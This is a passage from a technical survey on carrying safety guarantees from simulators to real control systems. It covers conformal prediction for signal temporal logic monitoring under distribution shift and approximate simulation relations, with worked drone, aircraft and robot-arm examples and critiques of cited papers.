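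The largest tolerated radius can also distinguish between policies with the same number of failures. If two drones each complete 1,000 flights without a failure, but one clears the 60-foot limit by 20 feet and the other by one foot, their tolerated radii are identical in total variation and KL divergence, but the first drone's Wasserstein radius is much larger. The Wasserstein radius is in feet, so an engineer can compare it with known errors in the altimeter or the rotor model.

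A tolerated radius is reassuring only if the real system is likely to be within it. At a total variation radius of 0.017, no observer could tell a simulated trajectory from a real one more than 50.9% of the time. Few simulators of physical robots are that accurate. With a less accurate simulator, the real failure probability may still be below 2%, but the worst-case argument does not guarantee it.

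A large tolerated radius can also be misleading. If a simulator has no mechanism for a crash, its crash probability is exactly zero and the largest tolerated KL radius is infinite, but a real drone that crashes once in ten flights is outside the set at any finite radius. Comparing policies by their tolerated radii can mislead too, because the distance between the simulator and reality depends on the policy. For example, one drone might tolerate an average displacement of two feet but fly close to walls, where the simulator is off by three feet. It is in a worse position than a drone that tolerates one foot but stays in open air, where the simulator is off by an inch.

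## Conformal prediction for signal temporal logic under distribution shift

An engineer issues a satisfaction certificate before a drone flies. During the flight, a monitor can use the readings so far to predict the rest of the flight and judge whether the drone will meet its specification. Conformal prediction bounds the error of such a prediction, using the errors the same predictor made on earlier runs. It needs no model of the dynamics and works whether the predictor is good or bad. However, the new run must come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If the earlier runs were simulated and the new one is real, the method needs a correction.

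### From past errors to a bound on the next one

The survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explains the basic method. The engineer chooses a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a prediction turns out to be, such as the error in a predicted altitude. The engineer then computes this score on K fresh runs, the calibration data, and sorts the results. For a permitted failure rate δ, the threshold C is the p-th smallest score, where

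p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The score of the next run is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof requires the K + 1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent runs from one distribution meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to K + 1, so it is among the p smallest with probability p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. With nine runs and δ = 10%, p is 9, so the threshold is the largest score. With eight runs, p is still 9, which exceeds the number of scores, so no finite threshold exists. A finite threshold requires K to be at least (1 − δ)/δ.

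The predictor must have been trained on other runs, because its errors on its own training data are usually too small. Each run supplies only one score, because successive altitude readings within a flight depend on each other and so are not exchangeable.

### The calibration set in hand

The probability 1 − δ is an average over calibration sets. In a small robot navigation example, Lindemann and colleagues drew a new calibration set and one new test case 500 times. With a 95% target, the bound held in 96.3% of repetitions for calibration sets of 100 runs, 94.7% for sets of 500 and 95.7% for sets of 1,000.

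An engineer has one calibration set and uses its threshold on every flight. The threshold's coverage is the share of future runs whose scores fall below it. If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage varies across calibration sets following a Beta distribution with parameters p and K + 1 − p. With an 80% target and 2,000 calibration runs, 95% of calibration sets give a coverage between about 78.2% and 81.8%, and nearly half give less than 80%. With 20 runs, about one set in nine gives less than 70%.

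Choosing a higher rank yields a guarantee for the one set in hand. A simple version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, replaces 1 − δ with

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β) / 2K),

where β is the permitted chance of drawing a bad calibration set. For 2,000 runs, δ = 20% and β = 5%, the threshold moves from the 1,601st smallest score to the 1,656th. An exact binomial calculation, the one Vincent and colleagues use to bound a quantile of the cost, needs only about the 1,630th. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses the Hoeffding version because its controller keeps one calibration set throughout operation. The result has the same two probabilities as a satisfaction certificate: with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration runs, at least 80% of future runs have a score below the threshold.

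### A prediction about one run

To monitor an STL specification, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* defines the score of a run as its predicted robustness minus its true robustness. A large score means the prediction was too optimistic. If the score is at most C, the true robustness is at least the predicted robustness minus C.

The earlier specification requires a drone to stay at or above 60 feet for four seconds and to be at 78 feet or more at second 3 or 4. The readings so far are 90, 74 and 66 feet, and the predicted readings for seconds 3 and 4 are 72 and 83 feet. The "always" part has a predicted robustness of 6 feet and the "eventually" part 5 feet, so the whole formula has the smaller value, 5 feet. If C is 3 feet, the lower bound on robustness is 2 feet, and because this is positive, the monitor predicts that the drone will satisfy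 the specification.

With δ = 20%, the 80% guarantee is an average over all flights, so it does not imply that this flight has at least an 80% chance of success. The paper remarks that a positive lower bound implies a satisfaction probability of at least 1 − δ. That would follow if the lower bound were a constant, but it depends on the readings so far. Suppose the monitor predicts success on only 10% of flights. All of these could fail without violating the guarantee, because they are fewer than the permitted 20%.

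Under the guarantee, the probability that the monitor predicts success and the flight then fails is at most δ. If δ = 0.2 and the monitor predicts success on 90% of flights, at most 22% of those flights fail (0.2/0.9), and the policy's satisfaction probability is at least 90% − 20% = 70%. Computing either bound requires knowing how often the monitor predicts success on the real system.

A certificate issued before the flight needs no prediction. The score can be the negated robustness of a complete run, which reduces the method to counting failures. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses such a score. After k failures in N runs, it assigns the safety probability a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For 1,000 runs without a failure, the 5% point of this distribution is 99.7%, the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound. The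 Clopper-Pearson proof is the safer justification, because the conformal argument fixes the rank before anyone sees the scores, and k is known only afterwards. Conformal prediction therefore adds little to a certificate based on counting, and its advantage is that it can use what happens during a flight.

### Correcting the threshold for a shift

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) adapts conformal prediction to data whose distribution changes. The STL monitor applies this method to an f-divergence ball of radius ε, one of the ambiguity sets described in the previous section. The calibration runs come from the distribution at the centre of the ball, and the new run may come from any distribution inside it.

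The correction uses two functions. The first, g(β), is the lowest probability that any distribution in the ball can give to an event whose probability is β at the centre:

g(β) = smallest z in [0, 1] with β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side of the inequality is the two-outcome divergence from the previous section. The second function, the inverse g⁻¹(τ), is the largest β for which g(β) is at most τ. It gives the simulator coverage needed to keep coverage τ after the shift. For total variation distance, g subtracts ε and g⁻¹ adds it, with both results clipped to [0, 1].

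The paper's main example has an 80% target, a total variation radius of 0.142 and 2,000 calibration runs.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage required after the shift, 1 − δ | 0.8 |
| Coverage needed in the simulator, g⁻¹(0.8) | 0.942 |
| Multiply by 1 + 1/K to correct for the finite sample | 0.94247 |
| Apply g, which gives the adjusted target | 0.80047 |
| Apply g⁻¹, which gives the adjusted quantile level | 0.94247 |
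| Multiply by 2,000 and round up | 1,885th smallest score |

For total variation, the last two applications of g and g⁻¹ cancel, and the rank is (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up. This rank is enough because the 1,885th score covers at least 94.2% of simulated runs on average, and the shift can remove at most 14.2 percentage points, leaving at least 80%. The uncorrected threshold, the 1,601st score, guarantees only about 65.8% after such a shift. To guarantee 80% with 95% confidence for the calibration set in hand, the engineer needs about the 1,902nd score.

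The coverage needed in the simulator, 1 − δ + ε, must be below 1, so the radius must be smaller than the permitted failure rate. Otherwise the shift could move a share δ of the runs to scores higher than any in the simulator, and no finite threshold would be safe. When ε is below δ, the minimum number of calibration runs is

K ≥ (1 − δ + ε) / (δ − ε).

The example requires 17 runs, compared with four without a shift. A 99% target requires 199 runs if ε is 0.005 and 999 if ε is 0.009, but no number is enough if ε is 0.01. The KL divergence has no such cut-off. With an 80% target and a KL radius of 0.2, 28 runs are enough, provided that the simulator can produce every outcome that the real system can.

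The assumption limits the distance between trajectory distributions, while the threshold depends on the distribution of scores. By the data-processing inequality, an f-divergence cannot grow when each trajectory is replaced by a function of it. We used this earlier for verdicts, and it also applies to scores. A radius that is valid for trajectories is therefore valid for the scores of every specification and every predictor.

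### Finding the requirement at risk

The method described so far, which the paper calls direct, produces one number for the whole formula. If that number is negative, an operator can't tell which part of the specification is at risk of being violated. Two interpretable variants compute a lower bound on the margin of every elementary condition, such as h ≥ 60, at every future time. They then combine these bounds with the usual minimum and maximum rules. This works for formulas without "not", because lowering one margin in such a formula never raises the robustness of the whole formula.

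Variant I bounds the error in the predicted state. It surrounds each predicted state with a ball and takes the worst value of each condition inside the ball. Variant II bounds the error in the value of each condition directly, so it doesn't have to search a ball for the worst value. Both divide the error at each future time by the largest error seen at that time in separate data, and use the largest of these ratios as the score of the run, so one threshold covers all times. An older method from *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* divided the permitted failure rate δ among the H predicted steps. In the example, with five steps, the distribution-shift radius would have to stay below 0.2/5 = 0.04 instead of 0.2.

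In the drone example, suppose Variant II allows an error of 4 feet at second 3 and 6 feet at second 4. The altitudes are then at least 68 and 77 feet. The "always" half keeps a margin of 6, but the "eventually" half drops to −1, so the monitor can no longer predict success. The operator can see that the risk is missing the climb to 78 feet, not falling below the 60-foot floor. The direct method predicted success in the same situation. The interpretable variants are more cautious because they assume the largest permitted errors occur at all times simultaneously.

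### The F-16 and robot arm experiments

In the example with radius 0.142, a simplified F-16 fighter must stay at or above 60 feet for 105 time steps. The researchers took a single altitude trajectory from a simulator and added independent Gaussian noise to each reading, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for "deployment". A neural network trained on 500 runs predicted the last five readings from the earlier ones. The researchers measured coverage 50 times, each time drawing 2,000 new calibration runs and 100 new deployment runs. With the direct method, only the corrected threshold reached the 80% coverage target. With the interpretable variants, even the uncorrected thresholds reached it, because those variants are already conservative.

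The radius of 0.142 applies to the score distributions. The trajectory distributions are much further apart, with a total variation distance of about 0.74 for 106 independent readings. This exceeds the permitted failure rate of 0.2, so using the trajectory distance as the radius would give no finite threshold. The experiment's guarantee relies on the smaller distance between the score distributions, which depends on the specification and the predictor and is hard to judge from knowledge of the aircraft.

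The second experiment used a Franka robot arm in NVIDIA's Isaac simulator. The arm had to carry a box to a target, presenting it to a human inspector on the way and staying within a speed limit near the inspector. In the calibration runs, the box started at a random point in a 20-centimetre square. For deployment, the square was shifted by one centimetre in each direction. The direct method used 1,500 calibration runs and an estimated radius of 0.051, which moves the threshold from the 1,201st score to the 1,278th. The interpretable variants used a radius of 0.076, and their coverage exceeded 80%.

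The trajectory distance would have been usable here. The two squares overlap in 90.25% of their area, so the distance between the distributions of starting positions is 0.0975. If the start determines the rest of the run, the distance between the trajectory distributions is the same, which is below 0.2. An engineer who knew how far the squares might move could have calculated this radius without any deployment data.

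In both experiments, however, the researchers estimated the radius from deployment runs. They computed scores for 1,000 runs from each distribution for the F-16 and 800 for the arm, fitted smooth density curves, and measured the distance between the curves. Smoothing can hide real differences, sampling noise can create false ones, and the estimate has no confidence level. Anyone with 800 deployment runs could instead calibrate on them directly, without a radius. The researchers say they estimated the radius to validate the method. The experiments therefore support the correction when the radius is about right, but they don't show that an engineer can find such a radius before deployment.

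Both deployment distributions were also simulated, so neither experiment measured the gap to a physical machine. For the arm, the researchers kept only runs in which it finished placing the box. The coverage figures therefore exclude failed grasps, which a satisfaction certificate would have to count.

### Drone swarms

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which can also express requirements on how machines are connected. In their example, a drone in a swarm must avoid obstacles, reach a goal and always have a sufficiently fast link to some drone flying below 50 metres, which can communicate with an observer on the ground. The score is again predicted robustness minus true robustness, so the theorem still applies unchanged.

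The experiments simulated swarms of five, seven and ten drones, with 500 calibration runs and an 80% coverage target. The only intended shift was a drop in the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9. For five drones, the corrected direct method covered more than 80% of runs in most repetitions, while the uncorrected one fell short. The estimated radii were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for five, seven and ten drones. For a separate STL requirement on a single drone, the radius was 0.172, so a speed change of less than 2% used up most of the permitted radius of 0.2.

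With ten drones, the direct method took about 0.09 seconds to check a flight and Variant II about 0.19 seconds. Variant I took 7.8 seconds because it has to search for the worst state in each ball.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three predictors, with a 70% target and a radius of 0.217. In a single experiment with 100 test flights per predictor, coverage was 78%, 69% and 87%. Chance could easily explain the 69% falling below the target. The least accurate predictor had the highest coverage because its large errors raised the threshold and made the bounds very cautious. A more accurate predictor makes the bounds more informative, but the guarantee does not depend on the predictor's accuracy.

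### Reweighting the calibration runs

A worst-case correction is more conservative than necessary if the engineer knows what has changed. Suppose 10% of the calibration flights were in wind and the rest in calm air, but half of the real flights will be windy. If the drone still behaves the same way in a given wind, this is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for each input does not.

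*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles this by weighting each calibration score by the likelihood ratio of its input, the new probability divided by the old. A calm flight gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a windy one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The new flight also counts, as it does in the unweighted method, and its weight is placed at an infinite score. With 90 calm and 10 windy calibration flights, the total weight for a new windy flight is 50 + 50 + 5 = 105. If all the windy flights have higher scores than the calm ones, an 80% target requires the 97th smallest score, whereas the unweighted method would use the 81st.

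Uneven weights make the result less stable. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which is 36 for these 100 flights. The weighted guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) derives coverage bounds for the specific calibration set used, also assuming the likelihood ratio is known.

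Weighting by wind or starting state cannot correct a simulator with the wrong dynamics, because the simulator and the real system then produce different outcomes even for the same input. Treating the whole trajectory as the input avoids this problem in principle, but the weights become extremely uneven. In the F-16 example, replacing the sums in the formula with their expected values gives an effective sample size of about 1.2 for 2,000 runs. If the real system can produce trajectories that the simulator cannot, no finite weights exist.

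In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply weighting to the related problem of learning an STL formula that classifies trajectories, for example as normal or anomalous ship movements. They refine the formula with a small amount of deployment data, then use conformal prediction to determine which labels remain plausible for a new trajectory. Their coverage guarantee assumes the exact likelihood ratio, but their experiments estimate it from the distances to nearby trajectories and clip the estimates to a fixed range. Their threshold formula also omits the weight that the 2019 method places at infinity for the new trajectory, so that method's finite-sample guarantee does not directly apply.

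Wang and colleagues found that weighted and ordinary conformal prediction gave almost identical results on both of their datasets. They suggest that refining the formula had already brought the two score distributions close together. If so, the experiments support the refinement but provide little evidence about whether the weights would correct a larger shift.

### Generating calibration data for the current environment

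Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the radius small by moving the centre of the ball. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment has changed. A diffusion model, which is a generative neural network, learns how the distribution of prediction errors depends on this quantity. In operation, the vehicle measures the quantity, uses the model to generate calibration scores for its current value, and calculates a threshold from them. A planner then keeps the vehicle clear of every position the other vehicles might occupy within the resulting error bounds.

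Scores are easy to generate, but drawing more of them does not make the model more accurate, just as running a simulator more times does not reduce its error. Rahaman and colleagues therefore add a correction for the distance between generated and real scores, using a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits the largest displacement. If some coupling moves no score by more than r, raising the threshold by r preserves the guarantee. Unlike a total variation radius, r does not have to be smaller than the permitted failure rate.

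The tests used a traffic simulator with two other vehicles, whose average sideways speed was the measured quantity. Of ten shifted environments, five supplied training data for the diffusion model and five were new to it. The target was 90% coverage. When the planner never revised its initial plan, collisions occurred both with a fixed calibration set and with uncorrected generated scores. With the correction, the planner reached the target coverage and was almost always safe in all ten environments. Replanning prevented many collisions even when coverage was too low, so a good safety record is not by itself evidence that the error bounds are valid.

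The weak point is still the radius, which Rahaman and colleagues either estimate from test data or bound using the diffusion model's validation error. For an environment without data, they pool data from the most similar known environments, which is reasonable but carries no guarantee. The safety theorem also requires the planner to find a feasible plan at every step. Other vehicles may react to the planner, a form of the policy-dependent error discussed earlier, but the paper leaves this case to future work. With 500 to 1,000 generated scores, each step took less than half a second to compute, which may still be too slow for a simulation that advances by an eighth of a second.

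### A shield around a learned policy

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) puts a conformal monitor inside the control loop. A policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, and the airspeed must stay within 5% of a set value for the last ten seconds of a one-minute flight. A linear model predicts the next airspeed, and conformal prediction puts an interval around it. A shield looks six steps ahead and changes the throttle if the worst case within the intervals would violate the specification.

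The experiments compared the plain policy, a rule-based shield that limits how fast the throttle can change, and the conformal shield. All three met the specification in every run under normal conditions. The hardest test combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of the target speed, and it narrowed the permitted band to 2% over the last five seconds. In this test, the plain policy succeeded in 60% of runs, the rule-based shield in 75% and the conformal shield in 95%.

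Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the counts are 12, 15 and 19. If the runs were independent, the conformal shield's advantage over the plain policy is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily produce a difference as large as the one between the two shields. The conformal shield's 19 successes in 20 runs give a lower bound of only about 78% on its satisfaction probability in that test, at 95% confidence.

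Conformal prediction does not give Beirami and Islam the strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift that they describe. They calibrated the intervals under normal conditions and give no radius that would cover the stress test. They also allowed each one-step prediction to fail up to 30% of the time. Over six steps, these failure rates could add up to more than 100%, so the intervals guarantee nothing about the whole look-ahead or the whole flight. The calibration data also came from the plain policy. When the shield changes the throttle, the aircraft can reach speeds and engine settings that were rare in those data, so the shield itself causes a distribution shift.

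## Carrying a guarantee from one model to another with approximate simulation relations

Conformal prediction needs data but no equations. Approximate simulation relations, a tool from control theory, need equations for two models, and use them to prove that the models' outputs stay close. A guarantee for the simpler model, such as a simulator, then carries over to the more complicated one at a known cost. ("Simulation" here means that one system can imitate another's moves. It has nothing to do with running a program many times.)

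### Imitating every move

For two systems A and B without randomness, a relation is a set of pairs, each consisting of a state of A and a state of B. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) gives the standard definition, under which a relation is a simulation relation from A to B if every starting state of A is paired with a starting state of B, paired states have the same output, and whenever A can move to a new state, B can also move so that the new states form a pair. B can therefore reproduce any output sequence of A. If the same pairs also form a simulation relation from B to A, the relation is a bisimulation, and the two systems satisfy the same temporal specifications.

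Exact simulation relations are too strict for most engineering because two models of a machine almost never produce identical outputs. *Towards Scalable Synthesis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2016) credits Girard and Pappas with the approximate version, in which the outputs of paired states may differ by a distance of up to ε.

### Two numbers for systems with randomness

When both systems are stochastic, even the best imitation sometimes fails. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) therefore bounds both the output error and the probability of failure. The outputs of paired states differ by at most ε. From any pair, and for any action in the simpler model, the complicated model has an action such that the next states are also paired with probability at least 1 − δ.

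That probability requires a joint distribution of the two next states, called a lifting. A lifting is a coupling of the two transition laws, like the one behind the horizon bound, but the next states only have to be paired by the relation, not identical. If the relation pairs only identical states, ε is 0, the smallest possible δ is the total variation distance per step, and the result is again the horizon bound. A wider relation tolerates small differences. For example, two deterministic simulators with slightly different friction are at total variation distance 1, but with such a relation they can have δ = 0 and a tiny ε.

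For a run of N steps from paired starting states, the guarantee transfers as follows:

satisfaction probability in the complicated model ≥ probability of the tightened specification in the simpler model − [1 − (1 − δ)^N].

A trajectory meets the tightened specification if every trajectory within ε of it meets the original one. The proof is the coupling argument behind the horizon bound, with pairs in place of identical states. As long as the states form a pair, the outputs differ by at most ε, so a run that meets the tightened specification in the simpler model meets the original in the complicated one. (If the starting states are random and also fail to pair with probability δ, the exponent is N + 1.)

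### A drone over ten steps

Let ĥ be a drone's altitude in the simulator and h its real altitude, both in feet. At each step

ĥ′ = ĥ + û + w and h′ = h + u + w + g,

where û and u are the commanded climbs and w is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 feet. The simulator omits g, the push from air currents. Suppose that g is between −1 and 1 foot except with probability at most 0.001 per step, whatever happened before. The policy aims for 70 feet and commands a climb of −0.5 × (altitude − 70).

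The lifting uses the same noise w in both models. The gap between the altitudes then halves at each step before the push is added:

h′ − ĥ′ = 0.5 (h − ĥ) + g.

If the gap is at most 2 feet and the push at most 1 foot, the next gap is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 feet. All pairs of altitudes within 2 feet of each other therefore form a relation with ε = 2 and δ = 0.001. The table shows a run with a steady downward push of 1 foot.

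| Step | Noise w | Simulated altitude | Real altitude | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 68 | 67 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 68 | 66.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | +1 | 70 | 68.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | −2 | 68 | 66.125 | 1.875 |

The specification is to stay at or above 60 feet for ten steps, so the simulated drone must stay at or above 62. Suppose it does so in all 1,000 runs. At 95% confidence, the simulator then meets the tightened specification with probability at least 99.7%. The loss from δ is 1 − 0.999^10, or about one percentage point, so the real drone stays at or above 60 feet with probability at least 98.7%. The horizon bound would be almost useless here, because a one-foot push shifts the next-state distribution by a total variation distance of 0.26, which allows a loss of up to 95 percentage points over ten steps.

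An engineer can trade a larger ε for a smaller δ. If the push exceeds 1.5 feet only once in 10,000 steps, then ε = 3 and δ = 0.0001 also work. The loss falls to 0.1 percentage points, but the simulated drone must clear 63 feet.

As with the Wasserstein guarantee, the result depends on how strongly the policy corrects deviations. Haesaert and colleagues show that if each step multiplies the difference between the states by L and adds an error of at most c, the states stay within c/(1 − L) of each other. Here L = 0.5 and c = 1 foot, so the states stay within 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 feet.

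Their example is a building with two heated zones. The simpler model leaves out the noise and the outdoor temperature, and they chose ε = 0.16 degrees and δ = 0.073. In a simulated run of 200 steps, the error exceeded 0.16 degrees four times, while δ allows about 15 times on average. However, with this δ, transferring the guarantee lowers the guaranteed probability by 53 percentage points over ten steps and by almost 100 over 200 steps. Each time the error exceeds ε, their controller resets the simpler model's state so that the two models' states are related again. They expect the building to meet its specification "with a high confidence", but the theorem does not prove this for the full run.

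### Turning one model's actions into the other's

The two models don't have to take the same action. An interface function calculates the complicated model's action from the simpler model's action and both current states. For the drone, three interface functions give three different values of ε:

| Climb commanded on the real drone | Next gap | Largest gap in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| û | gap + g | 10 feet |
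| û + 0.5 (ĥ − h) | 0.5 × gap + g | 2 feet |
| û + (ĥ − h) | g | 1 foot |

The 2-foot interface is the one used above. Substituting û = −0.5 (ĥ − 70) into it gives −0.5 (h − 70), which is the original policy applied to the real altitude. The guarantee therefore covers the policy that the engineer tested. The other two interfaces produce different controllers: the 10-foot interface replays commands computed for the drone's simulated twin, and the 1-foot interface steers the drone towards the twin's altitude.

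Steering towards the twin requires the simulator to run on board. In Haesaert and colleagues' algorithm, the controller measures the machine's new state, then draws the simpler model's new state from the lifting conditioned on that measurement. For the drone, the controller would have to divide the observed movement into noise and push, which requires knowing how both are distributed. If the two states stop forming a pair, a recovery controller takes over. The theorem holds for any recovery controller because such runs already count as failures.

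The correction also uses up thrust. In *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) require the corrected command to stay within the machine's limits.

Most papers in this area design a controller together with its guarantee. A certificate for a finished neural network needs an interface like the 2-foot one, which leaves the policy unchanged. To prove the relation, the engineer has to bound how much the network's command can change when its input changes slightly, everywhere the drone might fly. This is easy in the example because the policy's command is a straight-line function of its input.

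### Subtracting the loss during the run

Subtracting 1 − (1 − δ)^N at the end charges every run for N steps, even if it finishes its task after five. Haesaert and Soudjani avoid this for specifications that some finite part of a run can show to be satisfied, such as "reach the dock without hitting a wall". They use dynamic programming, the same kind of backward calculation as in Yang's game against nature. Let V(x, q) be a lower bound on the probability of success from state x of the simpler model, where q records progress on the task. They start with V = 0 and repeatedly replace it with

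V(x, q) = average over next states of [1 if the task is complete, otherwise V(x′, q′)] − δ,

with negative values set to 0. To account for ε, they use the worst progress that any output within ε of the simulated one could produce. A simulated robot within ε of a wall, for example, counts as having hit it.

Suppose a simulated robot docks with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise keeps trying, and δ is 0.001. The table compares the lower bounds for the real robot.

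| Time limit | Success probability in the simulator | Bound with the loss subtracted at the end | Bound with the loss inside the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 65.1% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| 45 steps | 99.1% | 94.7% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 steps | 100% | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 99.0% |

With no time limit, the recursion converges to the solution of V = 0.1 + 0.9V − 0.001, which is V = 0.99. Without the recursion, the best available bound is the one for a limit of 45 steps, which is 0.947.

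Haesaert and Soudjani prove that the loss in the recursion is at most δ times the mean number of steps until the robot either completes the task or can no longer complete it. In the example, that is 0.001 × 10, or one percentage point. Differences between the models after that moment don't add to the loss. The method therefore gives useful bounds for some specifications without a time limit, where the horizon bound gives none. It does not cover "never crash", which no finite part of a run can confirm.

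The recursion isn't always better. If the task always takes exactly 500 steps, the recursion subtracts 0.001 five hundred times and leaves 50%, while subtracting at the end leaves 0.999^500, or 61%. Both bounds are valid, so an engineer can use the higher one. For "stay above 60 feet for ten steps", every successful run lasts all ten steps, so there is little to gain from the recursion.

The recursion also needs the simpler model's transition probabilities, and a simulator that only produces runs does not supply them. An engineer with such a simulator can still use the mean-time result by estimating the success probability and mean time from the same runs, with a confidence bound on each.

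Making the model small enough for the recursion can also make the specification harder to satisfy. In a car-following example, Haesaert and Soudjani reduce three state variables to one, with ε = 1.23 and δ = 0.03. The output has to reach the range from −2 to 2 and stay there for a few steps. Tightening by ε shrinks this range to −0.77 to 0.77.

### One relation for a family of models

The proofs so far assume that the engineer knows the complicated model. In *Bayesian Formal Synthesis of Unknown Systems via Robust Simulation Relations*, Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues (2023) replace it with a family of models M(θ), where θ is an unknown parameter such as a payload mass. They first use measurements of the real system to calculate a credible set, which contains the true θ with probability 1 − α. They then prove a relation between one simple model and every M(θ) with θ in that set, and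 design a controller that meets the specification with probability at least p for all of these models. If the true system belongs to the family, then with confidence 1 − α the controller meets the specification on it with probability at least p.

The controller cannot use the true parameter θ, but in earlier relations the rule for translating actions or updating the simpler model's state could depend on it. Schön and colleagues leave up to δ of the probability uncoupled, which lets them use one rule for the whole family.

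*Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems* (2022) gives a simple case. The real system adds an unknown constant θ to each step, and the nominal model leaves it out. Since ε is 0, δ must account for the whole difference. In one dimension, if θ is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, δ is at least 0.04 and the loss over ten steps is about 33 percentage points. In the drone example, the push was much larger but the loss was smaller because the altitudes were allowed to differ.

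That push did not have to be constant or follow any particular distribution within its one-foot limit. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) develops relations for such mixtures of random noise and disturbances known only to lie in a set. The relations average over the noise and take the worst case over the other disturbances. This suits gusts, which can change at every step. For a payload mass, which stays the same throughout a flight, a family with one fixed θ is less pessimistic.

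### Relations from data and from parts

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that builds the simpler model from observed transitions. It divides the state space into cells and calculates an interval for each probability of moving between cells. The relation pairs each state with the cell that contains it, and δ is 0 because the intervals account for the error. The relation holds for every controller at once, with a chosen confidence over the draw of the data, so an engineer can use the same data to choose the best controller without the correction for selection described earlier.

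"Factored" means the method estimates each state variable's next value separately. This requires the noise to be independent across variables, but for a robot with four state variables and 810,000 cells, it reduces the model's memory use from 80 gigabytes to 3.4. With 25,000 samples for each combination of cell and action, the method certified a success probability of at least 86.8% at 95% confidence.

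Those samples came from the robot's equations. With nine actions, they amount to about 180 billion one-second transitions, which would take a physical robot almost 5,800 years to produce. Even the smallest data set, with 1,000 samples per combination, would take about 230 years and supported a bound of only 50%. For systems of this size, the method can therefore certify a simulator, but a physical robot could not produce enough data.

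Another way to reduce the computation is to prove relations for parts of a system and combine them. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) does this for the temperatures of connected rooms. The method handled up to 14 rooms, whereas building one model of the whole system failed beyond 10. The paper proves bisimulation, which relates the models in both directions, instead of one-way simulation. With a one-way relation, failing to find a controller for the simpler model does not show that the complicated model has none. A bisimulation can help settle whether it has one, but a certificate for an existing policy needs only one direction.

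Saharsh and colleagues compare noisy rooms with noise-free models and bound a moment of the temperature difference, such as its mean, instead of the probability of a large difference. *Symbolic Control of Stochastic Systems via Approximately Bisimilar Finite Abstractions* (Zamani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2013) had bounded moments in the same way for continuous-time systems. Both methods require a form of stability that keeps runs with similar starting states and inputs close together.

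If the mean difference is 0.1 degrees at every step, Markov's inequality limits the chance of a difference above 0.5 degrees to 20% at any one step. Over five steps, these bounds add up to 100%, so without further information the mean does not guarantee that the difference will stay within 0.5 degrees for the whole run.

### When the complicated model is a physical machine

This literature calls the simpler model "abstract" and the more complicated one "concrete", but the concrete model is usually also a set of equations. In Haesaert and colleagues' building example, the concrete model is linear with three state variables. Schön and colleagues note that when a method requires an exact stochastic model, its guarantees hold only for that model.

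Haesaert and colleagues prove that these relations can be chained. If one relation links a coarse model to a simulator and another links the simulator to a more detailed model, then the coarse and detailed models are also related, with the two ε values added together and the two δ values added together. An engineer can prove each of these links from the models' equations, but can't prove a link to the physical machine this way because nobody knows the machine's exact transition law.

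For the drone, that last link is the claim that, from every state the drone can reach, the push exceeds one foot at no more than one step in a thousand. Suppose the flight path passes a ventilation duct that pushes the drone down by three feet per step. The gap grows to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 feet and approaches 6. A simulated run that never drops below 62 feet can then correspond to a real flight that drops to 57 feet. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a drone that never passes such a duct.

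Using a family of models does not remove this problem. Suppose the family assumes a constant push θ, and all the measurements come from open air. More data shrink the credible set around the open-air value, which allows a higher p and higher confidence. But no value of θ describes the drone near the duct, so the certificate is still wrong about that drone even though it looks stronger. Schön and colleagues' experiments with their regression method also assume Gaussian noise with a known covariance, a known list of functions that make up the dynamics, and measurements of the full state. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods for identifying models with a simulation relation typically need full-state measurements. A drone whose thrust depends on an unmeasured motor temperature would not meet that requirement.

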